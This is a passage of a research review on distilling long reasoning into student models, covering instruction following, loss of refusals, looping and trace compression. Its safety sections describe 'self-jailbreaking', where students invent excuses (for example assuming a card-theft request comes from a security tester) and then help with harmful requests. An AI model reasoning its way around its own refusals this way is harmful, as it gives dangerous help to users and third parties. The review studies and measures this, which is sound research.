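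Further training doesn't always harm instruction following. In *Shorthand for Thought*, three reasoning models, including DeepSeek's Llama-70B student, learned to compress their traces with new tokens, and their prompt-level IFEval scores changed by at most 1.5 points. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) reports similar stability for a model that acted as its own teacher. Its score started at 82.5% and ended between 80.5% and 83.8%, depending on the training task. These models already followed instructions well, and none was learning long reasoning from another model for the first time, which is when the large losses appear.

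Other methods train instruction following directly. *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025) uses RL with a signal from the model itself and reports better instruction following without a loss in reasoning. *Think-with-Rubrics* has the model write a checklist of requirements before it answers and rewards answers that agree with the checklist.

Users may also want their instructions to apply to the trace, for example so that they can read it in their own language. The commas in the trace above the Italian haiku would then be a real failure. *ReasonIF* (2025) tests separately whether traces follow instructions, and fine-tunes models on synthetic traces that do. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) scores the trace and the final answer separately on both IFEval and MathIF to show where a model broke the rule. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) argues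 that SFT on whole traces treats one acceptable trace as the only right one, while RL penalises an entire trace for a single slip. It proposes training on small corrections instead.

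## Refusing harmful requests after training on harmless traces

Several groups have found that models often fulfil more harmful requests after training on reasoning data that contains nothing harmful. The groups disagree about why this happens, and some of the models they tested didn't get worse. They used other language models to judge the replies, since simpler programs usually can't tell whether a reply is harmful.

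### The same problems with and without traces

Ren and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison. Their students trained on the same math problems, either with the teacher's long traces or with only its short write-ups. They then tested the students on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests, 30 in each of ten categories. They deleted any trace from the students' responses before grading, so a student failed only if its final answer was harmful. The table gives percentages for the 14B student.

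| Qwen3-14B | Attack success rate | Responses with self-justifying passages |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| After training on write-ups | 23.3 | 31.0 |
| After training on long traces | 53.7 | 67.3 |

The untrained model fulfilled 60 of the 300 requests, the write-up student 70 and the trace student 161. The trace student's increase is too large to be chance, though the write-up student's could be. Qwen3-8B and InternLM2.5-20B showed the same contrast. Longer training repaired the damage on IFEval but not here, since the trace student fulfilled a larger share of requests at the end of training than on average across the checkpoints (44.8%).

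Both students trained on the same problems and final solutions for the same number of updates, so neither the math content nor fine-tuning itself can explain the difference. Better writing can't explain it either, because a separate scoring model rated the write-up student's answers to everyday requests higher. A more fluent student could otherwise have looked more harmful, since the judge gives its top grade only to detailed answers.

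The match doesn't show which feature of the traces is responsible. They contain doubts and changes of approach, but they are also much longer than the write-ups, so the student trained on far more text and may have changed more as a result. The trace student also reasons before answering a harmful request, so it can switch from refusing to complying before it answers. Ren and colleagues suggest that long traces teach a student to keep looking for a way around any obstacle, including its own tendency to refuse. Training another student on equally long traces that never change approach would test this explanation.

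The suggestion is based partly on reading the responses. The base model often refused in a sentence or two. After training on traces, the student would start with a warning, assume the request was "for educational purposes", and then give the harmful details with caveats. When asked about a risky investment, for example, it warned of extreme risk and then gave a strategy for trading with borrowed money.

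The team counted such passages with a program that flags a response if its reasoning contains at least three phrases from a fixed list. The 67.3% is a rough measure because the list includes legal and ethical caveats, which a thoughtful refusal might also contain, and because a longer text is more likely to reach three phrases.

Across checkpoints of the trace student, the share of flagged responses and the attack success rate had a correlation of 0.979. This is weaker evidence than the matched test because it comes from a handful of checkpoints in one training run, and two quantities that both grow during training will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. The student may also write justifications because it is already inclined to comply, rather than the other way around. In the matched test, the researchers chose which student got the traces, so the traces must have caused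 the difference.

The flagged phrases also don't always lead to harm. The write-up student's share of flagged responses rose by 25 points, but its attack success rate rose by only 3. Ren and colleagues accept that the correlation is only descriptive.

### Self-jailbreaking

Ren and colleagues used base models, which had not been tuned to refuse. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) mostly studied models built from ones already tuned to refuse. Jailbreaking normally means that a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, but in self-jailbreaking the user makes a plainly harmful request and the model comes up with its own excuse for helping. For instance, when asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model assumed that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences, and then helped.

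The study covers nine released reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They include two of DeepSeek's distilled students, three s1.1 models and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning. Two of the nine were trained to reason mainly with RL rather than distillation, including a 14-billion-parameter model from Huan and colleagues.

On StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful requests, attack success rates were 60% to 95% for the reasoning models and below 5% for the corresponding models without reasoning training. GPT-5 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and any answer graded above 1 counted as a success, even a mostly unhelpful one with a single useful detail. Ren and colleagues counted only answers graded 5, so their rates aren't comparable with these.

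A starting rate below 5% may come from the released Qwen3-14B, which has been tuned to refuse, rather than from Qwen3-14B-Base, the model Huan and colleagues used to train their RL model. The base model scored 20.0% in Ren and colleagues' stricter test. The s1.1 models are better evidence because they were trained from instruct models on only 1,000 examples.

Yong and Bach also used GPT-5 to flag traces containing sentences in which a model justified helping with a harmful request. They checked 250 traces by hand and found that 93.9% of the traces GPT-5 flagged contained such sentences, and that it flagged 93.0% of the traces that did. Depending on the model, these sentences appeared in 20% to 60% of the harmful responses. The models didn't copy them from the training data, since Yong and Bach searched the s1.1 examples for the most frequent wordings, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical",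 and found none.

In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model had correctly noted in its trace that the request was harmful or illegal. The definition partly explains this figure, because the instructions to GPT-5 described a self-jailbreaking model as one that rationalises while clearly understanding the harm. When asked directly, the models also classified 95% to 99% of the StrongReject requests as unsafe, but all the requests were harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

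To see what these sentences do inside a model, Yong and Bach studied s1.1-7B. They had its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answer the same questions under opposite instructions, such as always to help or always to decline. The difference between the average hidden states gives a direction $v_l$ for compliance at each layer $l$. They found a direction for perceived harmfulness in the same way, by telling the model to call requests safe or unsafe. A hidden state $h_l$ then gets the score

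$$\frac{h_l \cdot v_l}{\lVert V \rVert}$$

where $V$ is all the layers' directions joined into one long vector. A high compliance score means that the model's internal state resembles its state when it is told to help.

In 102 hand-checked cases, Yong and Bach stopped the trace at a self-jailbreaking sentence and had the model rewrite that sentence until it no longer made an excuse, leaving everything before it unchanged. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The rewritten sentences changed compliance by only −0.2 and perceived harmfulness by +0.1.

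They also added the perceived-harmfulness direction back to the hidden states right after the excuse. Without this intervention, the model then outlined how to do what the user asked in about 90% of cases. The more strongly they added the direction, the more often the model refused.

These experiments are good evidence that the excuses affect what the model does next. But the test with rewritten sentences measures internal scores, and counting how many final answers turned into refusals would show more directly how much harm the excuses cause.

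### Forgetting or self-justification

The rival explanation is ordinary forgetting. Earlier studies of models that don't write traces found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, because it changes parameters that refusing depends on. A distilled student might lose its refusals in the same way. The loss would then cause the excuses in its trace, since a model that still recognises harm but no longer refuses has to write something to get from recognising the harm to complying.

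A model can forget to refuse harmful requests while still recognising them as harmful, so the recognition that Yong and Bach cite as evidence against forgetting does not rule it out. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured refusal and recognition separately in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. They fine-tuned the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 10,000 harmless traces covering math, code and general reasoning. The share of HEx-PHI requests that the models fulfilled, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the smaller model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the larger one.

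The team then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input. One probe classified inputs as harmful or harmless, and it was still 98% accurate for both models after fine-tuning. This is better evidence of recognition than the StrongReject test because the probe was also tested on harmless inputs. The other probe predicted whether the model would refuse, and after fine-tuning it did no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

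Zhu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models can still recognize a harmful request but no longer act on that recognition. This is too strong, since GPT-4o-mini judged that the models fulfilled only a fifth to a quarter of the requests. The result also fits both explanations. Training may have damaged the internal signal for refusing, or the models may now decide whether to refuse while writing the trace, after the point where a probe on the prompt could detect the decision.

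Some of Yong and Bach's results point towards forgetting. In the case most favourable to their explanation, a model fulfils 60% of the requests and makes excuses in 60% of those responses. It still fulfils 24% of all requests without any excuse that GPT-5 could find, compared with less than 5% for the model without reasoning training. Yong and Bach acknowledge that other mechanisms may account for the remaining failures. In addition, s1.1-7B's compliance score was already strongly positive at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, whereas its starting model's score was strongly negative.

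The best evidence for self-justification is that reasoning models become much safer when prevented from thinking, a 2025 finding by Jiang and colleagues that Yong and Bach cite. If training had simply removed the models' tendency to refuse, they should be just as unsafe without a reasoning trace.

Models whose thinking mode can be turned on and off allow a similar test. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on SorryBench, another set of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of unsafe outputs.

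| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on, answer only | Thinking on, trace or answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8 | 11.5 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0 | 13.3 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5 | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9 | 9.1 | 12.3 |

Thinking made the final answers of all three Qwen models less safe but GLM-4.5-Air's safer. It changed the rate by 3 to 6 points, far less than the jumps after reasoning training in the other studies. But the developers of these models trained both modes, so the effect could be larger in a student trained only on math traces.

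A more direct test would make Ren and colleagues' trace student answer the HEx-PHI requests without writing a trace first. If its attack success rate fell from 54% to near the write-up student's 23%, the harm would come mainly from the reasoning. If the rate stayed near 54%, training would have weakened the refusals themselves. The student might answer badly in a format it had not trained on, so the test should also check that it still answers harmless requests properly.

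The results so far suggest both that training makes the model more inclined to help and that reasoning gives it a chance to justify complying with a harmful request.

### Which students lose their refusals

The effect on safety varies widely between models. Li and colleagues also compared models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with the same models before distillation, using requests with adversarial text added. Distilled versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B resisted better than the originals. On SorryBench, for example, the share of unsafe responses was 16.1% for Qwen3-8B and 9.0% for the distilled version. Distillation made little difference to Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but on another benchmark, AdvBench, it raised Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's share of unsafe responses from 7.9% to 58.6%.

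The Llama figures were not measured on plain requests, and a response counted as unsafe if either its trace or its answer was unsafe. This rule puts a distilled model at a disadvantage because, unlike an ordinary instruct model, it writes a trace. But counting traces added only 3 to 9 points in the table above, so it probably explains only a small part of the 51-point rise.

The starting model may matter more. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had been tuned to refuse harmful requests before distillation, while the three Qwen2.5 models were base models and had less refusal behavior to lose. But five models are too few to establish the pattern, and they also differ in size and family.

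Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning distillation systematically degrades safety. In their tests, distilled models tended to do worse under the strongest attack, but only one of the five clearly got worse under the milder one. Reasoning does not always make a model less safe. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking all reason before they answer, and they were the three safest of the 32 open models in the overall ranking, which included the strongest attacks.

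Zhu and colleagues found similar variation with their own training. They looked for models that became less safe while their reasoning scores held steady or improved, and only the 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models met both conditions. The 14B version did not meet both in two training runs, nor did Google's Gemma 3 4B or Mistral's Ministral 3 3B. The 3B Qwen model also did not meet both when it was trained on step-by-step math solutions without marked traces.

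A model that becomes less safe can still fail this test, because a drop in reasoning is also enough to fail. Gemma's safety results were mixed and its AIME scores fell. Ministral is a clearer exception because it didn't fulfil more harmful requests, but its reasoning got much worse. Its training may have gone too poorly for it to pick up either the benefits or the harms of the traces.

### Adding safety examples

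The simplest remedy is to include examples of refusals in the training data. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B on its original 1,000 reasoning examples plus 50 safety examples from the STAR-1 dataset, and did the same with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each safety example contains a trace that applies AI companies' published usage policies to a request. The table gives attack success rates with and without the 50 examples. WildJailbreak contains requests reworded to get past safeguards.

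| Model and benchmark | Reasoning data only | With 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, StrongReject | 80.2 | 4.9 |
| Llama 8B, StrongReject | 81.7 | 8.1 |
| s1.1-7B, WildJailbreak | 90.7 | 19.7 |
| Llama 8B, WildJailbreak | 94.1 | 24.6 |

The retrained s1.1-7B did as well as before on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. Using all 1,000 safety examples would have added little, at least for the Llama model, whose rates with the full set were 7.8% and 21.4%. A different method, RECAP, lowered those rates to 0.3% and 11.3%.

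So few examples could hardly have taught the models from scratch what is harmful. They more likely revived refusals that the models could still produce, as one would expect if training on harmless traces had suppressed the refusals without erasing them. About 37% of the retrained model's safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking sentences, but the model refused anyway. Its compliance score had fallen, which suggests that such sentences lead to a harmful answer mainly when the model is already willing to help.

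It isn't clear how many safety examples a larger training set would need. Fifty examples made up about 5% of this one, but they would be a tiny fraction of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples. If the share matters more than the number, developers would need tens of thousands. Phi-4-reasoning, whose much larger training set included safety data, showed only a minor regression, but nobody has published a version trained without that data for comparison. These attack success rates also don't measure whether the retrained models began refusing harmless requests.

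### Penalising the drift

Another approach is to stop training from moving the model away from refusal in the first place. Zhu and colleagues first located a safety direction in the original model. They gave it 520 harmful requests, each followed once by a refusal and once by the start of a compliant answer, and took the difference between the average hidden states. If $s_l$ is this direction at layer $l$, scaled to length 1, then the movement along it during training is

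$$d_l = (h_l - h_l^{\text{base}}) \cdot s_l$$

where $h_l$ and $h_l^{\text{base}}$ are the hidden states of the model in training and of the original. The new loss adds a penalty for this movement to the usual SFT loss, averaged over a chosen set of layers $M$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M} d_l^2$$

The team set the strength $\gamma$ to 0.5. Squaring keeps movements in opposite directions from cancelling out. If one layer moves by +3 and another by −3, their average movement is zero, but the average of the squares is 9.

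The team chose layers where fine-tuning had changed the model's response to harmful inputs much more than to harmless ones. For the 7B model, penalising five layers (15 to 19) was enough. For the 3B model, penalising layers 20 to 26 stopped those layers from moving but didn't restore the refusals, because later layers still moved as much as before. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 restored them.

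| Model | HEx-PHI, requests fulfilled | SafetyBench, correct answers | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 10.0 | 69.1 | 29.7 | 4.2 |
| 3B, traces | 20.3 | 57.9 | 28.6 | 5.8 |
| 3B, traces with penalty | 10.0 | 69.6 | 25.9 | 3.8 |
| 7B, before training | 13.3 | 79.5 | 33.3 | 10.4 |
| 7B, traces | 25.3 | 76.5 | 35.7 | 10.8 |
| 7B, traces with penalty | 11.3 | 79.4 | 31.3 | 15.0 |

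(SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge.)

The penalty brought both safety scores back to about their original levels. Zhu and colleagues say the method needs no safety training data, although it needs the 520 harmful requests to find the direction.

It is harder to tell whether the penalty preserves reasoning, because the traces had taught these models very little. Neither model clearly improved on GPQA or AIME 2024 without the penalty, and both finished slightly below their starting GPQA scores with it. A better test would use a student that gains a lot from distillation, such as Ren and colleagues' 14B model.

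The penalty also made the two models safer in different ways. After ordinary fine-tuning, most harmful responses had long traces. With the penalty, the 3B model's responses became less harmful, while the 7B model wrote long traces less often. The 7B result is consistent with the evidence that long reasoning contributes to the problem, but a developer who distils a model to make it reason would lose some of the reasoning the training was meant to teach.

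## Overlong reasoning and repetition in distilled models

Distilled students usually write far more than ordinary instruct models, and the extra text can help or hurt. If the puzzle is to make 30 from 4, 6 and 9, trying several combinations and then checking 4 × 9 − 6 makes the response longer but also more reliable. A student is overthinking if it already has the right answer but keeps looking for a mistake, perhaps until it switches to a wrong answer. It is in a loop if it writes "4 × 9 = 36" again and again until it reaches the token limit. Average response length doesn't distinguish between these cases.

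### How often students loop

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, counted loops in nine open reasoning models. Each model answered each of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and 2025 twenty times, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens. A response counted as a loop if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. The team chose this strict rule because a looser one, with 10 tokens and 10 repetitions, raised one model's rate from 4% to 49%, and nearly all the extra cases they read were harmless, such as reusing a long expression.

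The table gives the percentage of looping responses at temperature 0, where a model always writes its most likely token.

| Model | Source of its traces | Responses that loop |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Qwen student, 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen student, 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen student, 32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37 |
| DeepSeek's Llama student, 8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 54 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30 |
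| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10 |
| QwQ-32B | None (the OpenThinker3 teacher) | 4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | o3-mini | 43 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | o3-mini, then RL | 45 |

Within each family, smaller models loop more, but size isn't the only factor, since OpenThinker3-1.5B loops less than a DeepSeek student more than twenty times as large. OpenThinker3-1.5B also loops far more than its own teacher. The team found the same two patterns on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, so looping isn't confined to math.

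Raising the temperature makes loops much rarer. Most developers of these models recommend doing so, so the 76% figure doesn't describe normal use. Ren and colleagues, for example, tested their student models at a temperature of 0.6. But even at high temperatures, where loops largely disappear, the OpenThinker3 students write much longer responses than QwQ-32B.

Hard problems generally cause more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest third of the problems and 13% at the easiest third. The two Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems, because they often started looping after they had found and presented the answer, which they did more often on easy problems. They then kept repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

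### Why an easy step can win

Pipis and colleagues conclude that loops come from errors in learning. This is close to true by definition, since a student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher. The more useful part of their account explains why the errors take the form of repetition.

Suppose that at a certain kind of step, the teacher restates something it already knows with probability $r$ and otherwise takes the correct next step. The correct step is different in each of $n$ equally common situations, and the student can't tell the situations apart. It has to use the same probabilities in all of them. The SFT loss is then lowest when the student matches the overall frequencies:

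$$p_\theta(\text{restate}) = r \qquad\qquad p_\theta(\text{step } i) = \frac{1-r}{n}$$

If $r$ is 0.3 and $n$ is 5, the teacher takes the correct step 70% of the time. The student gives each of the five possible steps a probability of only 0.14 and restating a probability of 0.3. At temperature 0 it restates, returns to the same choice, and keeps restating. Restating is the student's most likely option whenever $n$ is greater than $(1-r)/r$, which is about 2.3 here.

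To test this, the team trained small models from scratch to find a path through a graph with five branches leading from a central point. The example paths moved towards the goal 70% of the time and jumped back to the start 30% of the time. Choosing the right branch was hard to learn, while jumping back was easy. At temperature 0, the model mostly bounced between the start and the centre. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random.

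Random sampling broke the loops but did not improve the model's choice of branch. In a version where the example paths sometimes included wrong branches, the model at temperature 1 reached the goal 72% of the time, but its paths averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Similarly, the OpenThinker3 students rarely loop at high temperatures but still write too much.

Loops also appeared when no step was hard to learn. In another version the example paths chose among the branches at random, so a perfect learner would find them all equally likely. The trained model had slight preferences, and they persisted. Its first choice was the same on consecutive visits to the centre 80% of the time, so it kept returning to branches that had already failed. Training on paths that favoured untried branches removed these loops completely. (These figures come from a corrected version of the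 paper, after the team fixed an error in how it had trained the small models.)

The evidence from real models is thinner. On one AIME problem about sorting pairs of letters into words, OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck repeating that each word has its letters in alphabetical order. The team cut the response where the loop began and had the student and its teacher, QwQ-32B, each continue from there five times at temperature 0. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. In 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7, GPT-5 found a key insight in 34 of the teacher's but only one of the student's. These results fit the account well, but they come from a single problem, which the team chose because the student had looped on it.

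### Length rises first, then falls

Response length also changes during training. In Ren and colleagues' runs, it rose sharply early on, when scores outside math were dipping, and fell as the scores recovered. The longest responses tended to come with the worst scores. The team also searched the programming and science traces for phrases that signal checking or a change of approach. Early in training, the student models' long responses kept exploring approaches that led nowhere. As scores recovered, the correct responses contained more checking, and later they became shorter and explored less.

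Larger students got through the phase of long responses faster and settled at shorter ones, while smaller students kept giving long responses until the end of training. Responses grew longer again in the most aggressive of the long training schedules, just as all scores fell. A developer could therefore use response length as an easily measured warning sign, although length alone doesn't show whether the student needs more training or has had too much.

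*CoT-Valve* (2025) had already reported that length first rises without a matching improvement, then falls as performance improves. *Through the Valley* found a similar pattern by varying the number of training traces instead. It trained nine Qwen, Llama and Gemma instruct models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 220,000 math traces from DeepSeek-R1. With 8,000 traces, even Qwen2.5-14B's average score on three math benchmarks fell from 50% to 45%. With 32,000, it reached 66% and wrote about 4,000 tokens per response, while the 7B model reached 53% with about 5,000. The smallest models had not fully recovered even after 220,000 traces, with Qwen2.5-0.5B down from 14% to 11% and Gemma-3-1B from 24% to 15%.

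Students given more traces presumably also had more updates, so this experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Ren and colleagues saw length fall while their students trained repeatedly on the same 20,480 traces, which suggests that the drop doesn't require new problems.

The students quickly adopted the style of long reasoning. After training on 8,000 traces, the share of Qwen responses that included reflection on the reasoning rose from under 5% to about 75%. Reflective responses from the 1.5B and 3B models were about 2,000 tokens longer than their non-reflective ones. Some of that gap may exist because harder problems require both more reflection and more text.

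A test on simple, generated arithmetic expressions removes most of that difficulty. Each expression has 5 to 15 operations on numbers from 1 to 100, and every intermediate result is a whole number. The model doesn't have to choose a strategy or recall facts. After training on 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from about 600 tokens per answer to 3,600, and its accuracy fell by 30%. Accuracy gradually recovered with training on more traces.

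*Through the Valley* attributes the losses to accumulated errors. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99 and never catches a mistake, it completes 10 steps correctly 90% of the time but 60 steps only 55% of the time. This is plausible, but training could also have made individual steps less reliable, and checking should catch some mistakes. Counting the errors per step before and after training would help tell these explanations apart.

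Questions with missing information, such as the area of a triangle with only one side given, would test whether a student model that has learned to keep trying approaches can recognise that none will work and stop.

### Human response times as a yardstick

Ideally, a student would write more on hard problems than on easy ones. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, measured difficulty by how long people take to solve a problem. An earlier study had recorded people's response times on arithmetic, syllogisms and other logic problems, comparisons such as who is taller than whom, and everyday judgements about causes. Hu, Peng and colleagues gave these problems to 14 models: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, the six students distilled from R1, and six instruct models of the same sizes and families. They correlated the log of each model's reasoning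 length with the log of the human response times.

| Models | Average correlation with human times |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 |
| Six instruct models | 0.53 |
| Six distilled students | 0.34 |

The team concludes that the students copied the length of R1's reasoning without learning when to use it. They also report that distillation multiplied output length by a fixed factor of about 2.44, whatever the difficulty of the problem. To get this number, they divided each model's average length $\bar C$ by its accuracy $A$ and fitted a straight line through zero:

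$$\frac{\bar C_{\text{student}}}{A_{\text{student}}} \approx 2.44 \times \frac{\bar C_{\text{instruct}}}{A_{\text{instruct}}}$$

This describes averages and can't hold for each problem. If a student wrote exactly 2.44 times as much as the instruct model on problem $i$, for every $i$, its log length would be

$$\log(2.44\, C_i) = \log 2.44 + \log C_i$$

The correlation between response length and human times is 0.34 for the students and 0.53 for the instruct models. Adding the same amount to every response would have left the correlation unchanged, so the students must have written much more on some problems and only a little more on others, in a way that fits human times less well. The factor also understates the growth in length, because the students were right more often (90.0% on average, compared with 85.7%).

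Other details weaken the claim that the students fell below their own starting points. DeepSeek built five of the six students from base models, not from the instruct models in this comparison. All the models also ran at temperature 0. Loops should be rarer here than on AIME because these problems are mostly much easier, but the length of any response that does loop has little to do with the problem's difficulty.

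Human time is also a questionable measure for a language model. It includes reading time and depends on working memory, which matters less to a model that writes everything down. People and models also find different problems hard. On the comparison problems, people got 72% right and DeepSeek's 32B student got 95%. On everyday causal judgements, people got 82% and the 1.5B student got 47%. A student that matched human timing would spend too long on some problems and too little on others. The instruct models reach a correlation of 0.53 without any training on long traces, so part of the correlation probably comes from simple features such as how many steps a problem has.

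Researchers also disagree about whether trace length reflects real computation. Hu, Peng and colleagues cite two 2026 papers arguing that it may be partly for show, and a reply finding that the traces of RL-trained models do track established measures of difficulty.

The team also made a comparison that doesn't depend on human times. Within each task, they measured how closely the length of each model's traces tracked the length of R1's from problem to problem. The average correlation was 0.32 for the students and 0.39 for the instruct models, a difference that could be chance. So even after training on several hundred thousand of R1's traces, the students were no closer than the instruct models to R1 in which problems got longer traces. But a small student may need longer reasoning on different problems than R1 does, so matching R1 isn't necessarily the right goal. A better measure would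 be how early in each trace the student could give the right answer.

### Giving up a right answer

In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) describe student models that reach a correct answer, write something like "Wait, let me verify", and change it to a wrong one. Other student models confidently stated falsehoods when answering factual questions, or repeated short phrases.

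The team had deliberately retrained these students' teachers to be bad at teaching, as a way for companies to stop others from copying a model. They used RL that rewarded a teacher for correct answers and for text to which a small model assigned low probability. Reversing the second reward produced teachers that were easier to learn from. The table shows the results, in percent, for Qwen3-1.7B after on-policy distillation from different versions of Qwen3-8B.

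| Qwen3-1.7B | Competition-style math | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 52.6 | 29.7 |
| Ordinary teacher | 50.2 | 45.7 |
| Teacher made easier to learn from | 61.5 | 54.6 |
| Teacher made harder to learn from | 21.5 | 12.3 |

The last teacher still scored 65.1% on the math problems itself, slightly more than the original.

The team looked for failures only among questions that the student had usually answered correctly before distillation and got wrong afterwards, so the examples show what kinds of failure occur but not how common they are, least of all in ordinary distillation. The student had already written the correct answer but failed to stop there. When the team gave the teacher the same partial response, including the correct answer, the teacher kept that answer 89% to 95% of the time. Zhan and colleagues connect this to the looping study's account and identify "stop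 and commit" as the step that is hard to learn.

Ordinary teachers can also steer students toward wrong responses. Zhan and colleagues had students write several responses to each question and compared the distillation loss on right and wrong ones. With unmodified teachers, the loss favoured a wrong response on 22% to 39% of math problems, depending on the models, and on up to 66% of questions in a hard knowledge benchmark. The loss adds up over tokens, so a wrong response can have a lower loss partly because it is shorter. Even so, on-policy distillation may reward confident errors on questions of fact.

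Researchers could measure how much rechecking lowers an ordinary student model's accuracy by comparing the first answer in each trace with the last. They would have to count both right answers that became wrong and wrong answers that became right, because rechecking is also what makes long traces helpful.

### Compressing the traces

Reasoning can be shortened through self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, or by shortening the teacher's traces before training the student on them. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two large teachers, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and gpt-oss-120B. It used two other models, Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-3-14B, to rewrite each trace while keeping the essential steps. The rewritten traces averaged 9% to 21% of the original length. The table gives overall accuracy for students trained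 on the Qwen teacher's traces, with all parameters updated.

| Student | Full traces | Compressed by Llama | Compressed by Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53.2 | 48.1 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 66.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6 | 83.4 | 81.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5 | 76.9 | 75.4 |

Students trained on compressed traces wrote reasoning that was 3 to 19 times shorter, but full traces gave the best overall accuracy for every student and both teachers. Compression lowered the accuracy of the three larger students in the table by 4.7 to 8.5 points in medicine and 1.4 to 4.0 points in science. Griot and colleagues suggest that medical traces are dense with facts such as drug names and doses, so shortening them removes more useful information. Most of the training questions came from medical exams, so the largest loss was in a subject the students had trained on.

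In math, training on compressed traces lowered the scores of Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B by a few points but helped Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 67.1% with full traces and 70.2% and 68.1% with compressed ones. The Llama student trained on full traces often reached the 8,192-token limit, especially on long calculations. The tests also used temperature 0, at which loops are most common. With a higher limit or some random sampling, full traces might have given Llama the better score too.

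Cutting each trace off at the same length worked less well than rewriting it. Students trained on the cut traces were usually less accurate or wrote more. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, used a median of 316 reasoning tokens after training on cut traces, compared with 148 after training on Ministral's rewritten traces of equal length. The student seems to learn the style of a complete short argument, which a cut trace doesn't provide.

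Training on short traces also doesn't guarantee that a student will stop. After training on Llama's compressed traces, the 0.8B student usually answered briefly but hit the limit on 23% of questions. Removing the reasoning altogether was worse, with Qwen3.5-9B scoring 55.0% and hitting the limit on 99.9% of questions.

### When the teacher joins the loop

*Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that on-policy distillation increased repetition, even though having the teacher score the student's own text should discourage loops. On a fixed set of math prompts, the share of repetitive responses rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% after it. One response contained "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

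Once a phrase has appeared many times in the student's text, both the student and the teacher give the highest probability to repeating it again. If the student gives the next token a probability of 0.99 and the teacher gives it 0.98, the training signal is log(0.98/0.99), or about −0.01, which barely discourages the repetition. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions reduced the divergence between the two models by a factor of 63. When given loops that the student had written, the teacher continued 93% of them.

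By contrast, the teacher QwQ-32B escaped the OpenThinker3 student's loop in the letter-sorting problem, where it took over just as the final loop began. Yu and colleagues' teacher was given loops that were already established. The models also differ, but the results suggest that a teacher can correct a loop early and becomes less useful the longer the loop lasts.

Agreement between the student and its teacher is a poor sign that training is going well. Training Qwen3-1.7B-Base only on the 60% of tokens where it agreed most with its teacher gave a math accuracy of 7.2%, compared with 14.6% when it trained only on the 20% where they disagreed most.

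The team's remedy, called TIDE, trains only on tokens with large disagreements. Where the student writes something the teacher finds very unlikely, TIDE replaces the usual signal $a_t$ with

$$h(a_t) = 2\left(e^{a_t/2} - 1\right)$$

Small disagreements barely change, so −0.1 becomes about −0.098. But the result can never fall below −2, so an extreme value such as −10 becomes about −1.99 and no longer dominates the update. TIDE also directly raises the probability of tokens that the teacher prefers but the student almost never generates, since the student can't learn from tokens it never generates.

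TIDE raised the same student's math accuracy to 20.2%, from 6.9% under ordinary on-policy distillation, and cut its average response from 22,395 tokens to 7,294. The method needs the teacher's probabilities for several candidate tokens at each step, so it doesn't work with teachers that return only text. The reported gains are on math benchmarks, so they don't show whether the student would stop looping in other subjects.

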